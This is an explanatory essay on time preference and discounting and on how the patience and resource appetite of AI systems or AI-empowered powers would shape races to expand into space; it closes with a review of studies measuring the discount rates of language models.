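# Time preference in AI systems and AI-empowered actors, and races to expand into space

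## What is time preference, and why would it matter for expansion into space?

In economics and philosophy, time preference is how much less an actor values an outcome because it comes later. It affects ordinary decisions about saving, borrowing and public works. It would also affect whether and how a very capable actor expanded into space, where most resources are so far away that nobody could use them for thousands, millions or billions of years.

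Suppose that two powers share the Solar System at a time when AI systems run most of their industry and much of their government. Either could launch self-replicating probes, which are uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from the material where they land. One power cares only about the next fifty years. The other cares about the next ten billion years, and values a gain at the end of that span as much as a gain tomorrow. The short-sighted power has almost no reason to send a probe to another star, but the long-sighted one does, because nearly everything it could ever own is beyond the Solar System.

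The example is worth taking seriously because the probes would copy themselves. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares them to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. A power that launched a few would not have to build the millions that follow. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) traces the idea through the physicist Frank Tipler, who stressed that such machines could explore the whole Galaxy, to Carl Sagan and William Newman, who warned that unconstrained replicators could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy and that wise civilizations might refuse to build them. Nobody has flown such a probe, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), by the engineer Alex Ellery, calls self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before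 the engines for interstellar flight.

### Discounting, and what resembles it

A discount rate is the proportional fall in value for each unit of delay, so a low rate means patience. Exponential discounting keeps the rate constant, so each further year of waiting reduces value by the same proportion, whether that year comes soon or a century from now. An amount A that arrives after t years is worth A/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly rate. Someone who discounts at 5% a year treats £100 due next year as worth about £95 now, and £100 due in fourteen years as worth about £50.

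Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and flattens with delay. The usual formula values a reward of size A after a delay t at A/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose a person with a k of 0.2 per day can have £100 today or £110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's £110 is worth about £92 to them now, so they take the £100. If we move both offers a month into the future, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the £110, because one more day matters little after thirty. An exponential discounter never reverses their preference in this way. Because the hyperbolic curve keeps flattening, a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter who look equally impatient over a month may also differ enormously in how much they value something a million years away.

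Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving began the modern economics of discounting, expressed conflicting views on time preference. He called a preference for earlier wellbeing "ethically indefensible", as Beard and Kaczmarek recall in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. But elsewhere he wrote of the eventual cooling of the world that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

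An actor can favour the near future for several other reasons that are easy to mistake for impatience. One is that it expects to be richer later. In the formula that economists derive from Ramsey's work, r = δ + ηg, r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the actor grows richer. With a δ of zero, growth of 2% and an η of 1.5, the actor discounts future consumption at 3% a year only because one more unit will matter less when it is richer. A patient actor may also want resources early so that it can invest them. In the extreme case that Beard and Kaczmarek describe, a saver with no time preference, in a world where savings always grow, would invest nearly everything and put off enjoying it for ever. Eagerness for resources now is therefore weak evidence of impatience,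 and we also need to know what the actor wants them for.

Danger has a similar effect. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an actor dies, is replaced or loses its holdings. If that rate is constant, the chance of still being there to enjoy a gain shrinks by the same proportion every year, as value does under exponential discounting, and an observer could not easily tell the two apart from behaviour alone. In his 2007 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a background risk of human extinction of 0.1% a year. Over a thousand years, that compounds to a 63% chance of extinction, and over ten thousand it leaves about one chance in 22,000 of survival. Nations are less likely to survive than humanity as a whole, and 80,000 Hours infers that they will discount distant gains more steeply than humanity should.

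Stern included this risk in δ, and Beard and Kaczmarek agree with him. The philosopher Derek Parfit wanted it counted separately, as part of the expected value of an outcome. For most purposes, the choice only affects how the calculation is set out. Parfit's method is more useful for expansion into space because an actor's hazard rate can change while its values stay the same. A power that settles a second star becomes harder to destroy, and it may plan further ahead for that reason alone. Greater safety would not have this effect on an actor that does not care about the far future.

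The ability to carry out long tasks is also distinct from time preference. A mason can spend thirty years working on a cathedral just for the weekly wage. An AI system might similarly manage a project for decades while giving no weight to the outcome, because its instructions or training reward each step. A system could also care about the year one million but be unable to follow a plan for a week. Competence at long tasks therefore shows only what a system could do if it were patient.

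### Appetite

Even a patient actor will expand to other stars only if it wants a large amount of the resources there. A resource-hungry actor gains roughly as much from the trillionth star as from the first. An AI system with the goal of running as many computations as possible would be close to this, and so might a movement that wanted as many happy lives as possible. A satiable actor gains little from resources beyond some modest amount. Most people are probably closer to satiable when it comes to their own comfort, and one star's output would keep a very large population comfortable.

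In Ramsey's terms, η reflects an actor's appetite for resources. A wholly resource-hungry actor has an η near zero, so the growth term drops out and the actor discounts only because of pure time preference and hazard. Combining the two traits gives four kinds of actor, each suggesting a particular behaviour at first sight.

| | Resource-hungry | Satiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | Launches probes early and sends them as far as they can go | Secures a long-lived home, perhaps with a spare, and leaves most stars alone |
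| **Impatient** | Grabs nearby matter, energy and territory, by force if force is quickest | Takes a modest share soon and then has little left to fight over |

These are the ends of two scales, and real actors would fall somewhere between. Satiable actors are also less peaceful than their column suggests. Impatient ones will still fight if there is too little nearby to satisfy them all. Patient ones eventually have to leave home because stars die, and Ellery considers surviving the death of its star the most obvious motive for an old species to travel between stars. But *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out that a civilization which moves once to escape a dying star need not spread across the Galaxy. Self-preservation therefore gives a satiable actor only a small part of the motive it would need to colonize a galaxy.

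### How far away everything is

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is a little over four light years away. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* mentions a study of fusion rockets that might reach 12% of the speed of light, and Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push very small sails with lasers to as much as 20%. The trip would take about 35 years at the lower speed and 21 at the higher. But a Starshot sail would fly past the star without stopping, and a probe that has to brake and start building would be heavier and probably slower. So even the nearest star is barely close enough to matter to an actor with a fifty-year horizon. The disc of the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of light speed would need about a million years to cross it without stopping.

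Space is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion is speeding up, so nothing that leaves here today, not even light, will ever reach the most distant galaxies. To find the limit, cosmologists divide light's future journey into short stretches, shrink each one by the factor by which space will have grown by then, and add them up over all future time, which gives a finite distance. *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) puts it at 16.59 ± 0.18 billion light years, measured as distances stand today. The paper defines the limit as the furthest place from which light emitted now could ever arrive here. The philosopher Toby Ord explains that by symmetry it is also the furthest place that anything leaving here now could affect. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it.

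The number of galaxies an actor could reach depends heavily on speed. A craft that sustains a tenth of light speed covers a tenth of the distance light would, and so reaches only a thousandth of the volume, perhaps 20 million galaxies. The reachable region is also shrinking. According to Ord, it loses about one part in five billion each year, or three galaxies, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound together by gravity, will still be within reach.

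A traveler moving at light speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. By the formula in *Cosmological horizons*, light that leaves today will have covered less than a tenth of the reachable volume after ten billion years. The long-sighted power in the opening example stops caring at that point, so it would give no weight to more than nine-tenths of what it could physically reach.

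All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, which cosmologists have begun to doubt. *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (Avila, Mena-Fernández and Vincenzi, 2025) describes measurements of exploding stars and of the spacing of galaxies that fit better if dark energy is weakening. The Dark Energy Survey first reported a deviation from the standard model of 3.2 standard deviations. Improved calibration has since reduced this to between 2.5 and 3, and physicists require 5 to claim a discovery. If the acceleration did stop, galaxies outside the Local Group would stay within reach even in the far future. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the doubts are growing and that some data hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. If the horizon is not closing, a patient actor loses one reason to hurry,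 which is the very distant deadline for reaching other galaxies.

### Rivals, and stars that nobody owns

A lone power loses three galaxies out of 20 billion to the expansion of space for each year that it delays, and could easily decide that better preparation was worth the loss. A race requires a multipolar world, one with several powerful actors, none of whom can control the rest. An actor that delays then also loses whatever its rivals take in the meantime, which may be far more than it loses to the expansion of space. Ellery makes this point about rival civilizations in the Galaxy, where the first to move occupies territory without competition, while later arrivals have to contend for it.

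A race also needs prizes that go to whoever gets there first. Unclaimed stars are like fish in the open sea: no one owns them, each boat keeps what it catches, and a crew that holds back leaves more for the others. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) named this situation and modelled colonization on the assumption that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems. Whether the stars are a commons depends as much on politics as on physics, though. Hanson (2008) holds that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate. If the powers at home divided the stars by treaty, and each could trust the others' probes to respect the division, each would keep its stars however late it reached them.

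Present law is far from that. 80,000 Hours calls the international framework sparse and out of date. The core of the framework is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The 1979 Moon Agreement tried to add demanding rules on natural resources, but the largest space powers did not join it. Countries have begun to fill the gap with their own laws. The United States passed one in 2015 that provides for its citizens and companies to hold private property rights in space, and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2023. These laws are aimed at asteroids and the Moon. There is no agreed way to claim other stars, and no one is in a position to enforce such a claim.

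A simple prediction is that patient actors who want more resources will race one another into space, because almost everything they value is far away and goes to the first to arrive. Impatient actors will ignore other stars and fight over what is close, such as land, energy, computing power, the asteroids and the Sun's light. A weakness of this prediction is that patient actors also need the nearby resources their impatient rivals want, because probes take matter and energy to build and launch.

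## How much is a distant star worth to an actor that discounts the future?

Suppose a star yields the same benefit every year to whoever holds it. If an actor discounts continuously at a constant rate of d per year and its probes need t years to reach the star, it values that star at e^(−dt) times an identical star it already holds. Proxima Centauri is about 42 years away at a tenth of light speed, so an actor with a d of 1% values it at about 65% of a star it already holds. A star 1,000 light years away takes 10,000 years to reach at that speed, and the same actor values it at less than 10⁻⁴³ of a star it already holds. An actor with a d of 0.01% values the more distant star at about 37% of one it already holds.

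A distant star is worth less than a near one, but there are far more distant stars. Whether deep space matters to an actor depends on which effect is larger.

### Cubic growth against a constant rate

Nothing travels faster than light, so an actor can acquire stars only as fast as its frontier can expand through space. If the frontier moves outward at a constant speed s, it encloses a sphere of radius st after t years. With ρ stars per unit volume, the sphere contains (4/3)πρs³t³ stars, so doubling the time multiplies the number of stars by eight. A resource-hungry actor benefits in proportion to what it holds, so the benefit it expects in year t, discounted to today at rate d, is proportional to t³e^(−dt).

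Holdings that grow as the cube of time grow by about 3/t in year t, which is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.0003% in year one million. Discounting takes away a constant proportion d each year. The two rates are equal in year 3/d, and every later year contributes less than the one before it. The total over all years is (4/3)πρs³ × 6/d⁴. The average date of that value, weighting each year by its contribution, is 4/d, and about 99% of the value arrives by year 10/d.

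The same limit applies to population. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) points out that if a population grows at 2% a year, the volume it colonizes must also grow at 2%, so its frontier must eventually move at nearly the speed of light. A sphere's yearly growth rate in volume is three times the speed of its edge divided by its radius, so even at light speed, growth drops below 2% once the frontier is more than 150 light years from home.

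| Yearly discount rate | Average date of the value (4/d) | 99% has arrived by (10/d) | Frontier's distance by then, at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 years | 1,000 years | 100 light years |
| 0.01% | 40,000 years | 100,000 years | 10,000 light years |
| One part in a billion | 4 billion years | 10 billion years | Under 1 billion light years, measured as distances stand today |

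An actor that discounts the future at 1% a year would claim the Sun's neighbourhood, which contains thousands of stars, and would place almost no value on the rest of the Galaxy. At 0.01%, it would claim a few per cent of the Galaxy's disc, or most of the disc if its probes flew at close to light speed, and it would ignore every other large galaxy. At one part in a billion, with probes flying at a tenth of light speed, it would claim between one and two million of the roughly 20 million galaxies it could reach.

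The total discounted value depends more on the discount rate than on the speed of the frontier. Halving the discount rate multiplies the value by sixteen, while doubling the speed multiplies it by eight.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) used the same mathematics to ask whether efforts to improve the far future are worth making. His d is a hazard rate, the yearly chance that some event, such as a later catastrophe, wipes out the effort's effect. If settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed and d is 0.01% a year, he finds that the value added each year peaks after 30,000 years and that 99% of the total has arrived after about 100,000.

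Tarsney also compares the value of settling other stars with the value of Earth, assuming that Earth supports six billion good lives and the average star 300 million. At a discount rate of 1% a year, settling other stars adds only about 3% to the value of Earth alone. At 0.01%, the stars are worth tens of thousands of times as much as Earth. The 3% is probably too low, because he spreads the Galaxy's stars evenly through a sphere 130,000 light years in radius, and stars near the Sun are actually packed around a hundred times more densely. With the real density, nearby stars could be worth more than Earth even to an actor that discounts at 1%. But the value of the stars relative to Earth is inversely proportional to the cube of the discount rate, so at 5% they would again add only a few per cent.

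Stars are not spread evenly on larger scales either. The Galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so an expanding frontier soon reaches its upper and lower surfaces and can then spread only sideways. Holdings then grow as the square of time, and the average delay before the actor receives the discounted value falls from 4/d to about 3/d, where d is the discount rate. Beyond the edge of the Galaxy there is very little to claim until the next large galaxy. In an evenly filled universe, cutting the discount rate to a tenth would multiply the value of expansion by 10,000. In Tarsney's model, cutting it from one part in a million to one part in ten million multiplies the value by only about thirty, because most of the gain comes from valuing more years of the same galaxy. An actor with a discount rate in this range therefore has a strong reason to expand within the Milky Way but much less reason to expand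 beyond it.

Cubic growth also ends, because accelerating cosmic expansion limits every colonized region to a finite size, as *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) notes. Even light would need about 100 billion years to reach nearly all of the available galaxies, so an actor that discounts at much less than one part in 100 billion per year already wants everything within reach. A lower discount rate would change only how long it wanted to keep it.

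### Goetz's calculation for the Galaxy

Phil Goetz gave a well-known informal version of the argument in *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagined colonists spreading at light speed from the centre of a flat galaxy 100,000 light years across, with 100 billion stars that thin out steadily towards the rim. The colonists make perfect use of every star the moment they arrive. After t years they hold roughly 120t² stars, ignoring a small correction for the thinning. Goetz based his discount rate on investment returns, assuming that investments double in value every ten years, or grow about 7% a year.

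Goetz concluded that 96.7% of all the value from then until the end of time would arrive in the first ten years, but he had the shares reversed. He took 5,805 of a total of 6,006 to be the first decade's value, when his own formula gives that as the value still to come after year ten. The first decade contributes about 3.3%. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly pointed out the error and gave the correct integrals. Goetz replied that if value halves every ten years, half of it should arrive in the first ten. That would be true if the colonists' holdings stayed constant, but his colonists start with almost nothing and hold a hundred times as many stars in year 100 as in year ten.

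The correction changes his conclusion less than one might expect. At a 7% discount rate, about 97% of the value arrives within a century and 99.99% within two. Colonists who discounted at that rate would care about the stars their grandchildren might reach but have no reason to plan for the other side of the Galaxy.

One way out that Goetz listed was for the colonists to learn to get more from each star, but he argued that physical limits would soon stop this. A more promising one would be a loophole in physics that allowed holdings to grow exponentially for ever, such as access to other universes. The researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that nobody can be certain there is no such loophole. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing can travel faster than light still sees a 1% chance of the larger gain. If holdings could grow for ever at a rate above d, the discounted total would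 have no limit, so even a tiny chance of this would dominate the calculation. An actor that strictly maximised expected value would then put its resources into speculative physics. Carl Shulman, another commenter, said that such possibilities did not motivate him without limit. He thought discounting was a poor way to represent his limited concern for distant galaxies, since he did not much mind whether strangers there flourished in five years or in a billion. In the terms used here, he is closer to satiable than impatient.

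### What interest rates reveal

Using a market rate of return makes the result look like a discovery about what real people care about. Goetz called it the right rate because all the investors on Earth had computed it together. The most detailed objection came from Steve Rayhawk in the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future*. He described two kinds of investor who both demand 7% a year. One cares 7% less about each later year. The other cares fully about something in the distant future, but will not tie up money at 3% when another investment pays 7%. They behave the same way in the market, so nobody can tell from interest rates which kind of investor people are.

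The second kind of investor is responding to opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. A patient power might decline to launch probes this year because factories at home double its capital every decade, so it can launch many more later. An observer would see it reject every project that returned less than 7% a year, but it would stop doing so when growth at home slowed, and would then turn to the stars. High returns at home can therefore delay expansion without making distant stars any less valuable to the actor. *Against discount rates*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, likewise accepts discounting for opportunity cost and for the risk of catastrophe, but rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family matters 5% more in 2008 than in 2009.

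Returns of 7% also cannot last long on galactic timescales. Capital that doubles every ten years grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a thousand years and about 10³⁰¹ in ten thousand, while the observable Universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Christiano pointed out that the speed limit Goetz used to cap the growth of holdings also rules out permanent exponential returns. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) makes a similar argument about climate policy, that consumption growth must eventually slow on a finite planet, so the discount rates governments apply to distant benefits should fall over time.

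In an economy that grew only by settling space, the growth rate g would be about 3/t, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and three parts in a million after a million. By Ramsey's formula, r = δ + ηg, the interest rate would also be 3/t if δ were zero and η were 1. Compounded over time, this rate makes the present price of a unit of output fall as 1/t³. Since output rises as t³, the whole output of year one million would be worth as much today as that of year one thousand. A constant discount rate makes the far future negligible only if that rate comes from pure time preference or a constant hazard rate.

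Some people probably have a high pure time preference. Gottlieb, in *Space Policy*, lists steep discounting between generations as an obstacle to colonizing space. But a high interest rate is poor evidence of a high pure time preference.

### Whose years?

A discount rate depends on how time is measured. For humans, calendar time and experienced time pass at about the same speed, so economists rarely have to choose between them. The two could differ for software, which could run much faster than a brain or stop and start.

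Goetz considered minds that experience 100 years in each calendar year and discount by experienced time, and calculated that all but a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value arrives in the first ten calendar years. This figure is correct, although Goetz's figure for minds running at unchanged speed is wrong.

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person and discounts at 1% per subjective year has a calendar rate of about 1,000% a year. To such a mind, a benefit one calendar year away is worth about 1/21,000 of the same benefit now. The average date of value from cubic expansion falls from 400 years, for a mind at human speed, to less than five months. Even a probe at light speed would need more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri, and that delay would reduce the star's value by a factor of more than a billion billion. Delay would matter greatly even within the inner Solar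 System, since a seven-month trip to Mars would leave about 0.3% of the value of whatever was waiting there.

*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, another LessWrong essay, argues that fast minds would stay at home. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year about every thirty seconds. Light would seem to it to move at 300 metres a second, the speed of a jetliner, and it could converse in real time only within a building. The trip to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed would seem to last 42 million years. The essay's argument is largely about opportunity cost. Resources spent on an interstellar expedition could instead go into denser and faster computers, which would bring benefits far sooner, and each increase in speed makes the expedition less attractive by comparison. On this view, advanced civilizations concentrate on computing at home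 instead of expanding into space, which might be why we see none of them.

One of several objections from readers was that a mind that thinks a million times faster might also live a million times longer in subjective time, so a 42-million-year voyage need not take up a large part of its life. How much this helps depends on why the mind discounts the future. If it discounts because it might die, and its chance of dying each calendar year is fixed, thinking faster doesn't change its discount rate per calendar year. Another commenter had this in mind when suggesting that a machine's discount rate would depend on its expected lifetime and how far ahead it could predict. But a mind with a pure preference for earlier experience could be certain of living to see the probes arrive and still not care about their arrival.

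Another objection was that only so much information fits in a small space. Hardware improvements must therefore end, and more computing would then require more matter and energy from elsewhere. This seems right, and it limits the essay's argument just as finite growth limits Goetz's, because an actor that turns inward for economic reasons would do so only while returns are better at home.

A fast mind can also slow down or switch itself off while it waits. In reply to Goetz, Shulman pointed out that someone who discounts by subjective time should go into storage while other people, or self-replicating probes, do the colonizing. Because no subjective time passes in storage, an actor that seemed too impatient to wait for the nearest star could wait ten million years without discounting the reward for the delay. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply this to whole civilizations in *That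 is not dead which can eternal lie*. They argue that a civilization that discounts to some extent could still rationally pause for a huge reward in the far future, provided that the pause is safe, that it misses nothing better meanwhile and that its members can agree to it despite their different time preferences.

Their conditions matter a great deal when there are rivals. A sleeping actor can still lose its property, and the hazards it faces build up over calendar time. It needs guardians that stay awake and are either patient or able to follow orders without needing patience. If it has them, whether it discounts by calendar time or subjective time can matter more than its discount rate. A mind that discounts at 1% per calendar year gains nothing by sleeping for 10,000 years, because the wait still divides the value of the prize by more than 10⁴³. If it discounts at 1% per subjective year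 instead, the time it spends asleep does not reduce that value.

### Hyperbolic discounters

Everything so far has assumed a constant discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount factor is 1/(1 + kt), which is close to 1/(kt) for long delays. If holdings grow as t³, the discounted value of each year's holdings grows as t², so each later year contributes more than the one before for as long as the frontier keeps moving outward.

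For the person from the previous section, with a k of 0.2 per day, the discount factor falls by a factor of about 10,000 between year 100 and year one million. Cubic growth multiplies holdings by a trillion over the same period, so year one million matters a hundred million times as much to this person as year 100. An exponential discounter who is equally impatient over a month would also value a reward thirty days away at a seventh of its immediate worth. At one million years, however, the exponential discounter's discount factor has about ten million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

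Even a very large k does not change this, because it scales down the value of all distant years by about the same factor and so barely changes their relative importance. A flat galaxy does not change it either, because holdings there grow as t² and their discounted value still rises in proportion to t. A steeper discount curve could change the result. If value falls as 1/(1 + kt)^b, yearly contributions from cubic growth eventually decline when b is greater than 3, and their total over endless time is finite only when b is greater than 4. With the ordinary curve, where b is 1, contributions stop rising only when the actor has taken everything it can reach. They then fall as 1/t, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time adds as much value as the last until the energy runs out.

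A hyperbolic discounter may nevertheless fail to act on this interest. Suppose that launching a fleet means giving up one unit of present comfort and that the prize arrives a million years after launch. With a k of 0.2 per day, delaying the launch by a year shrinks the sacrifice, as the actor values it today, to about a seventieth of a unit, but makes the prize only about a millionth less valuable. The actor therefore prefers to launch next year, and when next year comes it faces the same choice and delays again. It launches only if the discounted prize is worth around a million times the sacrifice. One cheap self-replicating probe might meet that condition, but a large defended fleet probably would not.

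*Against discount rates* describes this as a kind of war with one's future selves. An actor that foresees the problem can bind itself, for example by building an automatic launcher that its successors cannot stop. Shulman thinks people are already like this, caring more about themselves than about future generations, but hardly more about the hundredth generation than the hundred-and-first. He suggests that, if they could, they would commit to a policy that favoured the present generation and was much more patient afterwards. Handing long-term plans to an AI system would be one way to make that commitment.

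Goetz saw the inconsistency as a reason to reject hyperbolic discounting, and warned against building such discounting into a powerful AI. Rayhawk replied that the proof of inconsistency applies only to an actor that always measures delay from the present moment. An actor could instead attach fixed weights to dates, valuing the year 3000 at one level and the year 1,000,000 at another, whatever the current year. Its preferences would never reverse, and the weights could still fall slowly enough for distant galaxies to dominate its plans. A designer could give an AI system such a goal more easily than a person could adopt one.

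Uncertainty can also make a consistent actor resemble a hyperbolic one. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* shows that hyperbolic discounting can be rational for agents that are unsure of their future discount rates, and that it gives the far future much more weight. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) conclude that when the future rate is uncertain, the appropriate long-run rate falls over time towards its lowest possible value. Suppose an actor thinks rates of 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. For a benefit 10,000 years away, the higher rate gives a discount factor of about 10⁻⁴³ and the lower one gives 0.37, so the average is about 0.18 and comes almost entirely from the lower rate. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic discounting of the far-distant future*, prove a corresponding result for an actor that is unsure of its k. It should discount the far future using the harmonic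 mean of the possible values, which gives extra weight to the small ones. If 0.2 and 0.02 are equally likely, the harmonic mean is about 0.036.

Expansion greatly amplifies the effect, because the value of cubic growth is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the discount rate. An actor that gives a 99% chance to a rate of 1% and a 1% chance to a rate of 0.01% would get about a million times as much expected value from the unlikely rate as from the likely one. It would plan for expansion almost as if it were certain of the lower rate. This applies only to an actor that is uncertain about its own discount rate, as a government advised by economists might be. An AI system whose training had fixed a constant rate would have no such uncertainty, and its rate and choice of clock would determine how far it wanted to expand.

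## How patient are today's AI systems?

Most evidence on the time preferences of AI systems comes from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers test them much as psychologists test people, by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then varying the amounts and delays to find where the answer changes. A model that takes $100 now over $108 in a year, but would wait for $112, values $110 in a year at roughly $100 today. Researchers can fit a discount curve to several such points to estimate an interest rate or the hyperbolic discount parameter k.

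The usual test for people is the Kirby questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and his colleagues published in 1999. It has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. Each choice corresponds to the daily discount rate, k, at which someone would find the two offers equally good. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, k is (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016. For $11 today or $30 in a week, it is about 0.25. The scorer chooses the k that agrees with the most answers, and the result always lies between those two values.

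A reward loses half its value after 1/k days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a human k of about 0.013. At that rate, a reward loses half its value after 77 days, and a person would want about $575 in a year to give up $100 now. The $575 figure is high partly because the questionnaire uses small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones. It is also an extrapolation, since no delay in the questionnaire is much longer than six months. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) notes that a person's k stays similar enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. The scoring assumes a hyperbolic curve, so a k from this questionnaire is not evidence that the respondent discounts hyperbolically.

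### Do models follow a discount curve?

An early experiment, in February 2025, suggested that more capable models discount hyperbolically, as people do. Researchers offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. More capable models tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential curve worse. However, this trend describes only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers left the others out of their main analysis.

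*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) varied the later sum in finer steps and got a more mixed result. It asked 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-month delay, the later sum rose ten cents at a time. The study asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 of the 16 were between 4% and 8%.

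The models' choices were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means that every choice fits a single interest rate, all but one of the models scored at least 0.8. In a test of six models, giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference to the rates. Differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation.

Fish and colleagues also calculated the annual discount rate separately for each delay. Some models resemble exponential discounters, whose rate is the same at every delay, while others resemble hyperbolic discounters, whose rate falls as the delay grows.

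| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5's discounting is close to exponential. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is least patient over five years, which fits neither formula. GPT-4o's rate falls as the delay grows, as in hyperbolic discounting, but it falls too quickly at first for a simple hyperbola. A hyperbola that matched its one-month rate would still imply about 10% a year over five years, whereas its actual rate had dropped to 6.4% by six months and then stayed level. An ordinary interest rate of about 6%, plus a fixed charge of a little over 50 cents per $100 for any wait, would match its choices better. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, also falls too quickly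 at first for a simple hyperbola. Fish and colleagues mention hyperbolic discounting and the expected trouble of arranging a later payment as possible explanations for the high one-month rates.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much less order. The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices over sums of about 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the number of the first question at which it would wait. They repeated the test with the model told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to answer as a man, a woman, an AI, a finance minister, a survivor of a national disaster or a resident of Iran, Europe or the United States. From each answer they calculated a discount factor, the share of its value that a delayed reward keeps. The possible values ranged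 from 0.62 to 0.95.

A model that understood the instruction to be future-oriented should have been more willing to wait. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to the largest possible shift, and GPT-4o became less willing to wait. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave answers spread across the list. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also chose earlier rewards in the imagined disaster and later ones in the role of finance minister. None of the 12 models gave different answers for different countries.

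Fish et al. and Mazyaki et al. both tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the model discounted at a steady rate of about 6% for any delay of six months or more. In the second, its answers were almost random. The stakes differed, and so did the form of the answer. The model had to think through and explain its decision in the first experiment, but could give only a single number in the second. A model's apparent patience may therefore depend on whether it is given room to reason before answering.

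Reasoning does not always help, however. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether models require a larger premium for a longer wait, the most basic property of a discount curve, using sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. Most of the models did not, including several that reason before they answer. The choices of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, implied that it needed less compensation for a longer delay. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, although it discounted only weakly over short delays, and switching its reasoning on or off changed the premiums it required.

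Tak and colleagues also tried to make the models sad, because sadness makes people more impatient in this kind of experiment. They tried describing the emotion in the prompt and altering the models' internal activity directly. Neither method consistently produced orderly choices.

These were all open models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. The largest had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The result is therefore weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which were mostly consistent in the EconEvals tests. But it is a reason to be cautious about any published k, because a computer can find a best-fitting k for any set of answers, even answers that don't follow a discount curve.

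### Inside a small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a later version of the model whose choices had sloped the wrong way. They report that language models have a k below 0.005 on the Kirby questionnaire, between an eighth and a third of the human figure, which makes them considerably more patient than people by that measure. The effect of reasoning was again unpredictable. Writing out its thoughts before answering made a model with four billion parameters more biased towards the present, but made one with eight billion more patient.

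They then tested whether dates affect models' choices. In 960 prompts about investments, they offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline. If an investor needs the money within three years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so even a perfectly patient investor should take it. In 47% to 53% of cases, the small Qwen model chose the sum that would arrive too late. The split was nearly even because the model's answer depended on the order in which the options appeared, not because it rated them about equally. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

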